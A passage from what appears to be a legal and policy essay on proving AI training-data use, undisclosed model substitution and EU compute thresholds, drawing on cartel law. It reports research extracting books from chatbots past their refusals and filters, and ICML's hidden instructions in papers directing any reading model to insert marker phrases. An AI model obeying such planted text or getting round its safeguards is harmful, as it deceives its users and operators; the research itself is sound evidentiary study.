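The last row lists several ways an innocent agency could clear itself. It could report the cap to the authorities or publicly distance itself. Normally a company distances itself by telling the other participants, but an agency couldn't know who else had received the message, so the Court accepted a clear objection sent to the administrator. An agency that had systematically given discounts above 3 percent could use its sales records to show that the message hadn't affected its conduct.

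The Lithuanian court then had to assess each agency separately, which Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2017) suggested was perhaps the harder task. A court would face a similar problem if a data supplier told fifty developers that its collection contained pirated books. Under the reasoning in *Eturas*, sending the notice wouldn't prove that any of them had read it. But a court could expect a developer that read it to object, remove the books or explain itself.

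### Market shares and presumed harm

Merger cases lack a different kind of evidence, because nobody can observe a merger's effects before it happens. In *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963), the second and third largest banks in the Philadelphia area wanted to form a single bank with at least 30 percent of the local market. The Supreme Court held that a merger is illegal if it creates a company with an undue market share and significantly increases concentration, unless the companies clearly show that it is unlikely to harm competition. The Court did not set a minimum share for this rule, but held that 30 percent was enough.

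The rule means the government does not have to produce an elaborate forecast. Later courts have softened it so that it shifts only the burden of production. In *United States v. General Dynamics* (1974), a coal company rebutted the inference from its past sales by showing that it had already committed most of its reserves to existing customers and could hardly compete for new ones.

The presumption works because outsiders can estimate market shares and a theory links high shares to weak competition. The EU AI Act uses the amount of computing that went into training a model in a similar way. Training data disputes have no obvious equivalent, since a developer's share of the chatbot market is not evidence of whose books it copied.

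Once victims have proved that a cartel existed, the EU's 2014 Damages Directive presumes that it caused harm, and the cartel must prove otherwise. Victims would otherwise have to show what prices would have been without the cartel. They must still establish how much they lost, if necessary with the help of a court's estimate. There was good evidence for this presumption. *Quantifying Antitrust Damages* (Oxera and colleagues, 2009), a study for the European Commission, found that cartels had raised prices in 93 percent of the past cases it examined.

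Nobody has a comparable figure for AI. To justify presuming that a model was trained on a novel because it reproduces two of the novel's sentences, a legislature would want to know how often such models were trained on the book.

The directive also requires that national courts can penalise parties, third parties and their lawyers for destroying relevant evidence or defying a disclosure order. If a party does either, the judge must be able to treat the disputed point as proved against it. The penalty must be proportionate, but unlike the American Rule 37(e), the directive doesn't expressly require proof that the party meant to deprive its opponent of the evidence.

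### Paying insiders to confess

Presumptions help once somebody suspects a cartel, but many cartels escape suspicion for years. In *Price Fixing: The Probability of Getting Caught*, Bryant and Eckard (1991) studied 184 American cartels that prosecutors exposed between 1961 and 1988. They estimated from how long the cartels lasted that a cartel had at most a 13 to 17 percent chance of being caught in any year. The true figure may be much lower, because their sample contained no cartels that escaped detection.

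Leniency programmes are meant to raise that chance by making the members distrust each other. The first company to confess and hand over its evidence avoids the fine, while the others pay. The United States started such a programme in 1978 and in 1993 made immunity automatic for a qualifying company that confessed before an investigation began. The European Commission adopted its own programme in 1996.

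Suppose a cartel will earn each of its two members $20 million next year, and the authorities have a 15 percent chance of discovering it and fining each member $100 million. The expected fine is $15 million, so both stay in. Now suppose either can escape its fine by confessing first. A company that stays silent while its partner confesses loses the $20 million and pays the $100 million, so it should confess if it thinks its partner is more than about 5 percent likely to do so.

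The effect of leniency programmes is hard to measure because a fall in the number of exposed cartels could mean that fewer exist or that more are escaping detection. *Strategic Leniency and Cartel Enforcement* (Miller, 2009) uses the timing of discoveries to distinguish these explanations. If a programme improves detection, discoveries should jump when it starts. If it also deters new cartels, discoveries should later fall below their original level. About twenty years of Department of Justice cases showed both changes around the 1993 leniency reform. Miller estimated that detection rose by roughly 60 percent and that the formation of new cartels fell by about as much. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions about cartels that nobody observed, and on nothing else important having changed at the same time.

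The European evidence is weaker. *An Empirical Study of the European Corporate Leniency Program* (Brenner, 2009) examined 61 cases from 1990 to 2003. Investigations became about a year and a half shorter under the 1996 leniency programme, but Brenner found no clear evidence that it deterred cartels.

Laboratory experiments avoid the problem of hidden cartels because researchers can observe every cartel. In *Fines, Leniency, and Rewards in Antitrust* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2012), volunteers played a pricing game in which they could collude and report each other. Leniency reduced the number of cartels but made the surviving ones more stable. Prices fell only when the experimenters also paid a reward for reporting. Volunteers playing for small sums may behave differently from executives, but the result is a reason to consider rewards as well as immunity.

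Private lawsuits can undermine leniency, because a company that escapes the fine may still owe its customers damages. The Damages Directive therefore forbids courts to order disclosure of leniency statements and limits an immune company's liability for damages owed by other cartel members. The disclosure ban keeps some of the best evidence of a cartel from its victims, who have to rely on the authority's decision and other documents.

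A leniency programme would be harder to apply to AI because a developer can download a pirated novel alone, whereas a cartel has at least two members who can report each other. Leniency could still work where a developer bought its data from a supplier, or where two companies built a dataset together. For a developer acting alone, the nearest substitute is a reward for employees who report violations.

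### Rents set by software

Pricing software makes secret agreements harder to prove, since competitors can coordinate through a supplier without speaking to each other. Renters across the United States sued RealPage, whose software recommends rents, and about 50 large landlords. The renters alleged that landlords gave RealPage private data on their rents and vacancies, that its software used the pooled data to recommend rents to each landlord, and that the landlords accepted 80 to 90 percent of the recommendations. They also alleged that RealPage's advisers challenged landlords who deviated, and that the software was pricing more than four million homes by the end of 2022.

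Each landlord had a contract with RealPage, but the renters had to show an agreement among the landlords. The Tennessee court illustrated the difference with the example of five markets that buy trout from one fisherman. The markets have five separate contracts with him, but they form a conspiracy only if they also share an understanding, for example that each will charge 5 percent above the market price.

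In the rent-fixing lawsuit against RealPage, the renters thought they had direct evidence because an executive at one landlord had praised the software for helping companies that were "technically competitors" to "work together". The judge disagreed, because the remark showed an unlawful purpose only by inference, but considered it significant alongside the other evidence. Bisnow's *Judge Rejects RealPage's Motion To Dismiss Rent-Fixing Lawsuit* reports that the judge found it most persuasive that landlords had handed over private data. A landlord acting alone would have little reason to give its rivals such information.

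In December 2023 the judge let the main case proceed but dismissed a parallel one about student housing. According to Mondaq (2024), the student renters had not plausibly shown that the companies had market power in the regional markets at issue.

The main case, over RealPage's rent pricing, settled without a verdict, and the court has approved the settlements (Strupp, 2026, *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*). The settling companies deny wrongdoing, and the court has not decided who is right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*. Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims* covers a separate dispute over whether several states can continue their own case after RealPage settled with the federal government.

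California responded to such cases with AB 325, in force since January 2026. The California Legislature's *AB-325 Cartwright Act* (2025) bans using or distributing a "common pricing algorithm" as part of a price-fixing conspiracy, and coercing anyone to adopt the price that such an algorithm recommends. It also changes what a plaintiff must plead in any case under the Cartwright Act, the state's main antitrust law. The complaint must make an agreement plausible, but it need not include facts "tending to exclude the possibility of independent action".

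Lawyers disagree about how much California's new pleading standard changes. Paul, Weiss' *California restricts use of common pricing algorithms* contrasts it with a stricter federal rule, under which a complaint must include facts tending to rule out independent action. But when RealPage's co-defendants argued for that rule in Tennessee, the judge rejected the argument, holding that the rule applies later, at summary judgment under *Matsushita*. Morgan Lewis' *California clarifies antitrust pleading standard* (2025) treats the California change as a clarification.

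The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 325 (Aguiar-Curry)* (2025), an analysis of an earlier draft of the law, says the aim was to keep the federal requirement for plus factors out of California's courts. The law should therefore help accusers most in state court, since federal courts generally apply their own pleading rules. The law doesn't shift the burden of persuasion.

Business groups object that easier pleading will punish lawful pricing. They told the committee that the bill would discourage companies from using pricing software, and that small firms would suffer most because they lack large firms' data. An innocent company may settle because a defence would cost more, a danger that the Court saw in *Twombly* and that also arises under Proposition 65. The RealPage settlements come to about $90 for each of the four million homes, before lawyers' fees, so guilty and innocent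 landlords alike might have thought them worth paying. Kaplow's model of chilling counts such losses as real harm.

The committee replied that accusers must still plead facts that make a conspiracy plausible, so companies that show no sign of one should be safe. The Tennessee court's dismissal of the student case suggests a plausibility test can filter out weak claims. Federal judges elsewhere have also dismissed suits in which the software used only public information and its users had not agreed to follow its advice.

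*Matsushita* supports the objection less than it first appears to. The Court wrote that in most cases courts must weigh the danger of discouraging lawful conduct against the need to catch conspiracies. But it was protecting price cuts, which benefit customers, and it called the balance in such cases "unusually one-sided" because a failed attempt to drive out rivals loses money, which deters companies from trying. A scheme to raise rents makes money from its first month, so courts have more reason to worry about missing one.

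The business groups have a better argument about the definition. They complained that the draft covered independently designed programs that happened to use similar data. The final text covers only methods that two or more companies use and that draw on competitors' data, but it doesn't distinguish private data from prices that anyone can look up. It therefore still covers a landlord who uses shared software to check advertised rents. The landlord breaks the law only by conspiring or coercing someone, but may have to pay a lawyer to show that neither happened.

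## Experiments on proving training data use and undisclosed model use

An accuser in a cartel case needs evidence of collusion besides matching prices, and the novelist could similarly use evidence besides her two sentences. She might look for it by testing the model. Computer scientists have designed several kinds of test for this, as well as records that a developer could use in its defence. Each can be judged by whether it lets an outsider prove a breach and whether it lets an innocent developer prove that there was none.

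### Testing whether a model was trained on a text

A language model assigns a probability to each token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. Training raises the probability of the tokens that actually came next in the training text. Membership inference uses this effect to test whether a particular text was in the training data. To test a novel, for example, the tester runs it through the model, records the probability of each token, and concludes that the developer trained on the novel if the probabilities are unusually high.

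Deciding what counts as unusual is difficult because any decent model gives clichés a high probability, so the tester has to compare the novel with other texts. The tester must be certain that the developer didn't train on those texts. Otherwise, the tester can't measure the false-positive rate, which is how often the test wrongly flags an unused text. The texts must also resemble the novel in style, subject and date, or the test may only be detecting differences in those features.

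Early tests of whether a text was in a model's training data seemed to work well, partly because researchers compared old training texts with newer unused ones, which a test can tell apart by their dates. In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) tried five tests on models with up to 12 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), whose training data was public. They scored each test by how often it ranked a randomly chosen training text above a randomly chosen unused one, so guessing would score 0.5. Apart from computer code, almost everything scored below 0.6. They also found that unused texts share a lot of wording with training texts. On average, about a third of the seven-word sequences in the unused Wikipedia articles also appeared somewhere in the training data.

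Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argued that a better test wouldn't let an author prove that a model was trained on her novel. She would need to know how the model would have treated the novel if the developer had left it out, and finding out would mean training the model again without it. Comparing the published book with an alternative version that nobody ever saw doesn't solve this, because a model can learn about the published version from other sources. Suppose J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random, and "Leo Osborne" was as likely as "Harry Potter". A model trained only on Wikipedia and news articles would still assign the published version a higher probability, because those sources mention Harry Potter. Comparing the book with her early drafts would have the same problem, since fan pages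 quote the final text.

The tests might have scored badly because they used little compute. The best tests require the tester to train many other models, some with the text in question and some without it. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, trained more than 4,000 such models, with up to a billion parameters each. This kind of test clearly beat guessing, but its score never reached 0.7 under normal training conditions. It scored higher when a model was trained on the same data more than once. For one small model, two passes over half the data raised the score from 0.62 to 0.74.

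*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad et al., 2026) reports the most direct experiment so far, which compared a model trained on certain documents with one trained without them. The model trained without them was OLMo 2, a one-billion-parameter model that the Allen Institute for AI had published along with its training data and the order in which the model processed it. Banaei and colleagues repeated the final 50 billion tokens of main training with the same data in the same order, except that they replaced some of it with new documents. They had arranged the new documents in 7,814 pairs of similar texts and chose at random which text from each pair to insert.

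A single exposure left a trace. Among the 4,832 pairs of texts that were new to the model and that it processed once, the inserted document gained more probability than its partner in 85 percent of cases. But documents vary so much that this difference was of little use for accusing anyone of using a particular document. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 1 percent of unused documents, the main test caught only 3.8 percent of the used ones. That test relied on a perfect comparison model, which no real accuser would have, and the tests without a comparison model caught at most 1.6 percent.

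### What a flag is worth

Suppose some publishers test 1,000 works, of which the developer used 50. Their test flags 20 percent of the used works and 1 percent of the others. On average, that produces 10 true flags and 9.5 false ones, so there is a 51 percent chance that the developer used a flagged work. That would barely be enough to win a civil suit with no other evidence. If the real false-positive rate were 2 percent, there would be 19 false flags and the chance would drop to 34 percent, which is why the comparison texts matter so much.

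A 20 percent catch rate is generous, so the table also gives the result for the 3.8 percent catch rate that Banaei and colleagues measured, with the same 1 percent false-positive rate.

| Share of tested works that the developer used | Chance that a flag is right if the test catches 20% | The same if it catches 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 4% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 51% | 17% |
| 50% | 95% | 79% |

So a flag is much stronger evidence if there was already good reason to suspect the developer. If the novelist could show that the developer had downloaded a pirate library containing half of the tested books, even the weaker test would be useful to her. But a flag means much less if she is one of 10,000 authors who ran the test without a specific reason for suspicion, because about a hundred of them would get a flag and call a lawyer even if the developer had used none of their books.

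A clean result barely helps a developer show that it did not use a work. In the publishers' example, the test misses 40 of the 50 used works, leaving them among about 980 unflagged works. The probability that the developer used an unflagged work is therefore 4.1 percent, compared with 5 percent before the test. If the law required the developer to prove its innocence, the developer would need stronger evidence.

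When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of text, the main test detected 52 percent of posts from a question-and-answer site but only 5.5 percent of scientific papers. Repetition made papers easier to detect. The test detected 41 percent of the papers that the researchers inserted four times and 79 percent of those they inserted eight times, though these figures come from only about a hundred pairs each. Popular novels may therefore be easier to detect than obscure ones, because they probably appear more often in large collections of web text.

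Showing that a developer used a collection is also much easier than showing that it used any one work in it. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024) had already argued in *Scaling Up Membership Inference* that the tests succeed only when the tester pools many documents. In the OLMo experiment, a tester who accepted a false alarm one time in twenty needed 13 matched pairs for an 80 percent chance of detecting the use of a collection. The tester needed 87 pairs when the only comparison model was an earlier public version of the same model. A publisher with a long list of titles could assemble that many pairs, but the novelist, with one book, could not.

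Pooling documents makes a bad comparison worse, because the same error affects every document. Banaei and colleagues compared 13 scientific papers that they had never inserted into the training data with posts from the question-and-answer site. More than 99.9 percent of the time, the test wrongly concluded that the model had trained on the papers. The model had trained on other scientific papers, so it assigned higher probability to all such papers. In the same way, a developer that had lawfully licensed a thousand romance novels could look guilty of copying every other romance novel.

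For these reasons, a membership test is better suited to establishing an initial case than to deciding the final verdict. It might count as the "plausible sign" of use that a French bill would require before the developer has to respond.

### Getting the model to repeat the book

An accuser can avoid most of these statistics if the model repeats the text word for word, which researchers call extraction. This is strong evidence because a model is extremely unlikely to reproduce a long, distinctive passage exactly unless it trained on that passage. Researchers usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words.

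*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of each of 200 books was stored in 14 models that anyone can download. The results varied widely, even between two books that were both in Books3, a pirated collection on which Meta trained its Llama models. About 91 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book was in passages that Llama 3.1 70B would complete exactly at least once in a hundred attempts, given the 50 tokens before. For *Sandman Slim*, by Richard Kadrey, the figure was 0.38 percent. Kadrey was one of the authors suing Meta, and a test of this kind would have given him almost nothing to show a judge, even though his book was in the training data.

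Commercial chatbots are harder to test because their developers train them to refuse such requests and also filter their output. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) nevertheless recovered long stretches of books from four chatbots on sale in 2025. Counting only near-exact passages of at least 100 words, they recovered 95.8 percent of the first *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 percent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 percent from Grok 3 and 4.0 percent from GPT-4.1. The main step cost between $1.37 and about $120, which an individual author could afford.

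For most of the other books, they recovered 10 percent or less. They got nothing from any of the four chatbots for *The Duchess War*, a 2012 romance novel that is in Books3. They also got nothing for a novel published in July 2025, included as a check because it was too recent for the developers to have trained on. An outsider couldn't tell the two books apart from these results, so failing to extract a book doesn't show that the developer left it out of the training data.

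The 4 percent for GPT-4.1 has a different explanation. The chatbot refused to continue after the first chapter. A developer may have a good reason to install such a refusal, since it stops users from getting free copies of books, but it also stops the novelist from collecting evidence. To find out what the model has stored, a court may have to give the novelist's expert access to the version without filters.

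Access to a model's probabilities could reveal memorised text that rarely appears in its output. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) read these probabilities directly instead of waiting for models to produce the text. They set the threshold for memorisation by comparing each book with a later one by the same author, published after training had ended. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B had memorised 68.5 percent of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3 percent of the book would be likely to appear word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some of the other memorised passages would take longer than the age of the universe to appear. Even this more sensitive method found practically no trace of *Killer Instinct*, another book in the training data.

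The novelist could use the same approach if she has published another book since the developer finished training. The paper points out that Arthur Conan Doyle's estate could not. The comparison is especially important for short passages. In a test with Wikipedia articles, a model correctly completed 7.5 percent of ten-token passages from its training data, but the false-positive rate was 1.8 percent, so about a quarter of the apparent hits were not evidence of training. With 50-token passages, the rates fell to 0.74 percent and 0.04 percent.

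Litigants are already considering weaker evidence. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) reports that commercial models can reproduce large parts of copyrighted books after fine-tuning, or a little further training, on other books. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) disputes its headline figure of up to 85 to 90 percent of a book reproduced. The study gave the models detailed plot summaries, generated about a hundred times as much text as the book contained, and counted any five-word match. A phrase like "two cups on the table" could match by luck, and the study did not run the test on books the models had never trained on. Cooper accepts that some of the longer passages are genuine, but made the objection public because actual and prospective plaintiffs had been asking whether they could cite the study.

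Even a genuine extraction proves only that the model trained on those words, which may have come from somewhere other than the book. Cooper and colleagues ran their 2025 test on Phi 4, a model whose developer had not trained it on whole copyrighted books. It could still complete a few passages from one, but these were famous quotations, including lines from the King James Bible and a speech by Barack Obama. The novelist's two sentences could also have come from a quotation elsewhere. A long passage from chapter six that nobody has quoted would be stronger evidence that the model trained on her book.

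Extraction also can't show how the developer got its copy. The model would produce the same words whether the developer bought the book, licensed it or downloaded it from a pirate site. If the legality of the use depends on that, the court needs a purchase record or a download log, unless the model reproduces a misprint found only in the pirated edition.

### Planting a marker in advance

An author can also put the misprint there on purpose. Zhang and colleagues recommend this as one of three sound ways to prove training, along with extraction and watermarks. Suppose the novelist's publisher draws one of 1,000 equally likely random codes and hides it in the e-book. Later, an expert measures the probability the model assigns to each of the 1,000 codes. If the developer never trained on the e-book, the hidden code has only a 1 percent chance of ranking among the ten most probable. The publisher's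 random draw determines this false-positive rate, so nobody has to estimate it.

This method works only if the code doesn't spread to other texts. A memorable fake character would be a bad choice because reviewers would mention her, and her name could then enter the training data through the reviews. A string of meaningless characters is safer, but a developer that cleans its data may delete it. The publisher must also be able to show that it didn't choose the code after seeing that the model ranked it well. It could do this by depositing the code with a third party before publication.

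A watermark spreads the signal through the whole text. Software that helps write or edit the text uses words from a secret list slightly more often, and a model trained on enough of that text will do the same. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which testers could reliably detect this pattern when only 5 percent of the training text carried the watermark. Five percent of a large model's training text would be far more than a novelist could write in a lifetime, so this method suits companies that publish on an enormous scale.

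*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) proposes planting phrases and snippets of code in works to detect whether a developer trained on them, and says the method would be suitable for court. In one setup, a positive result is 73 times as likely when the developer used the data as when it didn't. Such a result would raise a 5 percent probability that a work was used to 79 percent. However, the figures come from 36,000 simulated trials based on earlier research, so a court would want to see the method work on real models first.

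None of these markers can help with a book that is already published. They also can't show that a developer didn't train on a book, because a marker may leave no trace even if the developer did.

### How a developer could prove its innocence

A developer accused on the basis of a membership test can attack the test. Rezaei and Liu (2022), in *On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks*, imagine an investigator presenting such a test to a judge and jury. The accused company responds by running the test on texts that closely resemble its training data but were not part of it, and the test wrongly flags many of them. That might be enough to defeat the claim if the novelist has the burden of persuasion, but a developer with that burden would still need evidence of its own.

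An innocent developer needs a reliable record of its training data and a way to search it. Before inserting their documents in the OLMo experiment, Banaei and colleagues had to make sure that the model hadn't already trained on them. They searched 8.3 tebibytes of published training data for any matching run of 40 words or more, and removed 156 candidates. The developer could run the same search for the novelist's book. The search could miss paraphrases and shorter matches, but it would let the developer answer her main accusation.

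She may suspect that the developer searched the wrong files. The digital fingerprint mentioned earlier, which cryptographers call a commitment, can partly address this. It is a short string of characters, called a hash, that reveals nothing useful about the data. If the developer arranges the files' hashes in a tree, an expert can check one file without opening the rest.

A commitment still doesn't prove that the developer trained the model on those files and nothing else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) tried to close this gap in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, with what they called a proof of training data. It works roughly like this:

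1. Before training, the developer commits to its data, its code and the random number that determines the order of the data.
2. During training, it regularly saves a copy of the model, called a checkpoint.
3. Afterwards, a verifier picks a few stretches between checkpoints, repeats the training for them, and sees whether it arrives at nearly the same model.
4. The verifier also tests whether each checkpoint gives extra probability to the data that the model had supposedly just processed.

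A model's memory of a text is strongest right after training on it, and the last step relies on this. Banaei and colleagues also found that the trace of an inserted document jumped and then faded, to about a fifth of its measured peak after 12,000 to 16,000 further updates. A developer that left a batch of data out of its records, or claimed to have used data that it hadn't, would have trouble producing checkpoints with the right pattern.

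The cost depends on how much the verifier repeats. Repeating 1 percent of a training run that cost $100 million would take about $1 million of computing, and the developer would also have to store the checkpoints and let the verifier see some of its data. This is reasonable for checking that a developer's account is broadly true, but it could easily miss a single book. If the novel appeared in only one of 1,000 stretches and the verifier repeated ten of them, the verifier would have a 99 percent chance of missing it. Repeated runs also tend to differ slightly for technical reasons, and those differences could hide the effect of one book.

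A developer could in principle use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it carried out every training step correctly without revealing its data. *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh et al., 2024) presents a system for doing this. The system took about 15 minutes per training step to produce the proof for an image model with 10 million parameters. At that rate, 10,000 steps would take more than three months, and leading language models are many thousands of times larger.

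These methods require the developer to prepare before training starts. If it saves no checkpoints, a verifier would later have to repeat the whole training run. If it doesn't commit to its data and their order in advance, it may be able to invent a training history. *Can Membership Inferencing be Refuted?* (2023) showed how a model's owner could answer an accusation with a record of training that never used the disputed text. The owner replaces the batches containing that text with others that would have changed the model in almost exactly the same way. Both innocent and guilty developers could produce such a record. In the economic models, this possibility raises *f*, the chance that a violator can fake a record.

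### Checking which model a service runs

Undisclosed model use raises the same two questions. For example, a customer who pays a company for online access to a large model can't see whether the company is running that model or a cheaper one.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) designed a test for this in *Model Equality Testing*. The customer sends the same prompts many times to the service and to a trustworthy copy of the model, then checks statistically whether the two sets of answers could have come from the same source. With about ten answers per prompt, the test typically detected a change 77 percent of the time. When they applied it to 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024, 11 gave answers that differed from the original model's. Some of the 11 may have compressed the model to save money or set it up wrongly, so the differences don't prove cheating. Whether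 such changes break a promise depends on what the companies told their customers.

The test needs a trustworthy copy of the model, which customers can get for Llama but not for a model its developer hasn't released. Cai and colleagues (2025) found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* that tests based on the text of the answers work poorly if a dishonest company uses a lightly compressed version of the model or swaps models for only some requests. The company could also recognise the test questions and send only those to the real model, much as Volkswagen's software recognised laboratory emissions tests.

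An honest company accused of undisclosed model use has a better defence than a developer accused over its training data. Cai and colleagues suggest running the model on secure hardware that can produce a signed statement of which model it loaded, so the customer doesn't have to infer this from the answers. But the company can't use this method to prove which model handled requests made before it installed the hardware.

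### Detecting text that a model wrote

The other kind of undisclosed use is an employee or student handing in a chatbot's work as their own. Software for detecting such text has improved a lot. A detector OpenAI released in January 2023 caught 26 percent of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9 percent of human writing. OpenAI withdrew it that July because it was too inaccurate. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang et al., 2023) found that seven detectors wrongly flagged an average of 61 percent of English essays by non-native speakers. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) reported much lower error rates for commercial products. The best of them could catch nearly all the AI text while wrongly flagging only one in 200 human-written texts.

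At a false positive rate of one in 200, a university that checks 10,000 honest essays would make 50 false accusations. The rate may be higher for kinds of writing that the researchers didn't include, and a new model or a determined editor can change how much the detector catches. A student who really wrote the essay can't prove it from the finished text. Drafts and the document's editing history could help clear the student, but people who didn't expect an accusation may not have kept them.

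In 2026, the organisers of ICML, a large machine learning conference, tried planted markers instead. They had assigned some reviewers to a policy that banned language models. They then added instructions to the papers, invisible to human readers, telling any language model to include two phrases in its review, drawn at random from a list of about 170,000. A reviewer who hadn't used a model would have almost no chance of writing both. The organisers found the phrases in roughly 800 reviews, checked them by hand, and rejected about 500 papers those reviewers had submitted, or around 2 percent of all submissions.

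This method works like the publisher's hidden code, and it gives much better proof than a detector because the organisers could calculate the risk of a coincidence. It caught only people careless enough to give a chatbot the whole file and paste in the result. A reviewer who noticed the odd phrases could delete them, so the other reviews may include many more violations. The organisers also can't tell from the phrases how much of a review the model wrote. Someone who wrote the criticisms and asked a chatbot only to tidy the grammar might have been caught, though that would still breach a complete ban.

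### Training on a rival's answers

Chatbot companies have begun to make accusations like the novelist's. A developer can improve its model cheaply by training it on a stronger model's answers, which is called distillation, and the leading companies' terms forbid customers to build competing models this way. In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of distilling its Claude models by exchanging more than 16 million messages with them through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That month, OpenAI made a similar accusation against DeepSeek to a U.S. congressional committee.

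The accuser is in a much stronger position than the novelist because every request passed through its computers. It has logs of the questions, payment details and network addresses, and can look for thousands of accounts behaving alike. Outsiders cannot verify most of this evidence. A court could order the accuser to hand over the logs, and the accused could then dispute who controlled the accounts.

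But the accuser's logs record nothing after the answers leave its computers. They can show that someone collected millions of answers, and perhaps who, but not that a particular model was trained on them. The accused might say it collected them to compare products or test its own. A presumption like the one in European cartel law would help here, since a company that collects a rival's answers on that scale and then trains a model has probably trained it on them.

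Testing the accused company's model is less conclusive. Its output may resemble Claude's or even identify the model as Claude, but people have posted so many chatbot answers online that training on ordinary web pages could produce both results. A watermark in Claude's answers would be better evidence, and an AI company produces enough text for one to work. The accusing company would still have to show that the watermark came from answers it sent to the suspicious accounts. It could do so by using a different secret word list for those accounts, if it started before the account holders had collected the answers they wanted.

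## Who must prove that a model is above or below a danger threshold

In a dispute over training data, somebody at the company usually knows what the developer did, but sometimes nobody knows whether a model can do enough to cross a capability threshold, including the people who built it. European lawmakers got around this difficulty by starting from the number of arithmetic operations that computers perform while training the model, which engineers can count.

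### The European presumption

The EU AI Act puts extra duties on developers of models with "systemic risk", who must test these models for serious dangers, reduce the ones they find, report serious incidents and guard the models against theft. A model belongs in this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The current text of the European Commission's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has them once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations.

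*Article 52* requires a developer to notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model crossing the threshold, or of learning that it will. The developer may include arguments that its model is an exception and presents no systemic risk. If it can't demonstrate this, the Commission must reject the arguments, and the model stays in the systemic-risk class.

The developer carries the burden of persuasion, and Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) interprets the Commission's guidelines the same way. By contrast, a presumption under U.S. Federal Rule of Evidence 301 would shift only the burden of producing evidence.

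Below 10²⁵ operations, the burden falls on the Commission. It can still put a model in the class, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, but it has to justify the decision using criteria in an annex to the Act. The developer can ask it to reconsider after six months if there are new reasons. The burden of proof can therefore differ for two almost equally capable models if one was trained with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and the other with 1.1 × 10²⁵.

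The presumption is fairer than it looks, because "high-impact" is defined by comparison with the leading models. Technology's Legal Edge explains that a developer can contest the classification with evidence about what its model can do. It could run the model on public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) and show that it trails the leaders by a wide margin, which is far easier than proving that it is harmless. A wrong classification also does fairly little harm, because the model stays on the market and its developer only has to do some unnecessary testing and paperwork.

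### Counting the operations

A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The six comes from adding up the operations in training. For each token, the computer does about two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how to adjust the parameters.

Meta published both numbers for its largest Llama 3.1 model, which has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10²⁵, nearly four times the European threshold. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, has 671 billion parameters but uses only 37 billion for each token, and only those 37 billion count in the formula.

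| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Above 10²⁵? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | Yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | about 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, counting parameters in use | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | No |
| DeepSeek-V3, counting all parameters | 671 billion | 14.8 trillion | 6.0 × 10²⁵ | Yes, wrongly |

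An outsider who knew only DeepSeek-V3's total size would overestimate its training compute eighteenfold and accuse an innocent company.

Many developers publish neither number, so outsiders must estimate from the hardware. Suppose a data centre has 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training uses 40 percent of that capacity. The chips then perform 8 × 10¹⁸ useful operations a second and reach the threshold in about two weeks. An outsider might learn the number of chips from purchase records or the building's power supply. But outsiders can't see whether the chips spent those two weeks training one model, training ten smaller ones or answering customers' questions.

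Hardware evidence is more useful for showing that a developer stayed below the threshold than for showing that it crossed it. A start-up with 200 of the same chips would need four years to reach 10²⁵ operations, so nobody needs to investigate it unless it rented more chips. A large company's hardware shows only that the company could have crossed the threshold.

A developer should know early whether its model will cross the threshold, because training a large model takes planning and the developer has to reserve computers in advance, according to a recital to the EU AI Act that Mishcon de Reya reproduces. Orrick notes that a notification may therefore be due before training ends. The developer does the calculation itself, using methods in the Commission's guidelines, as Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice* explains.

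That sum can include computation that does not show in the model's published size. Suppose a developer trains a model with 100 billion parameters on 14 trillion tokens, which takes 8.4 × 10²⁴ operations. It then spends another 2 × 10²⁴ on reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for good answers. Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" computation used for training, so the total is 1.04 × 10²⁵ and the developer must notify. An outsider who knew only the model's exact size and the amount of training data would have put it below the threshold.

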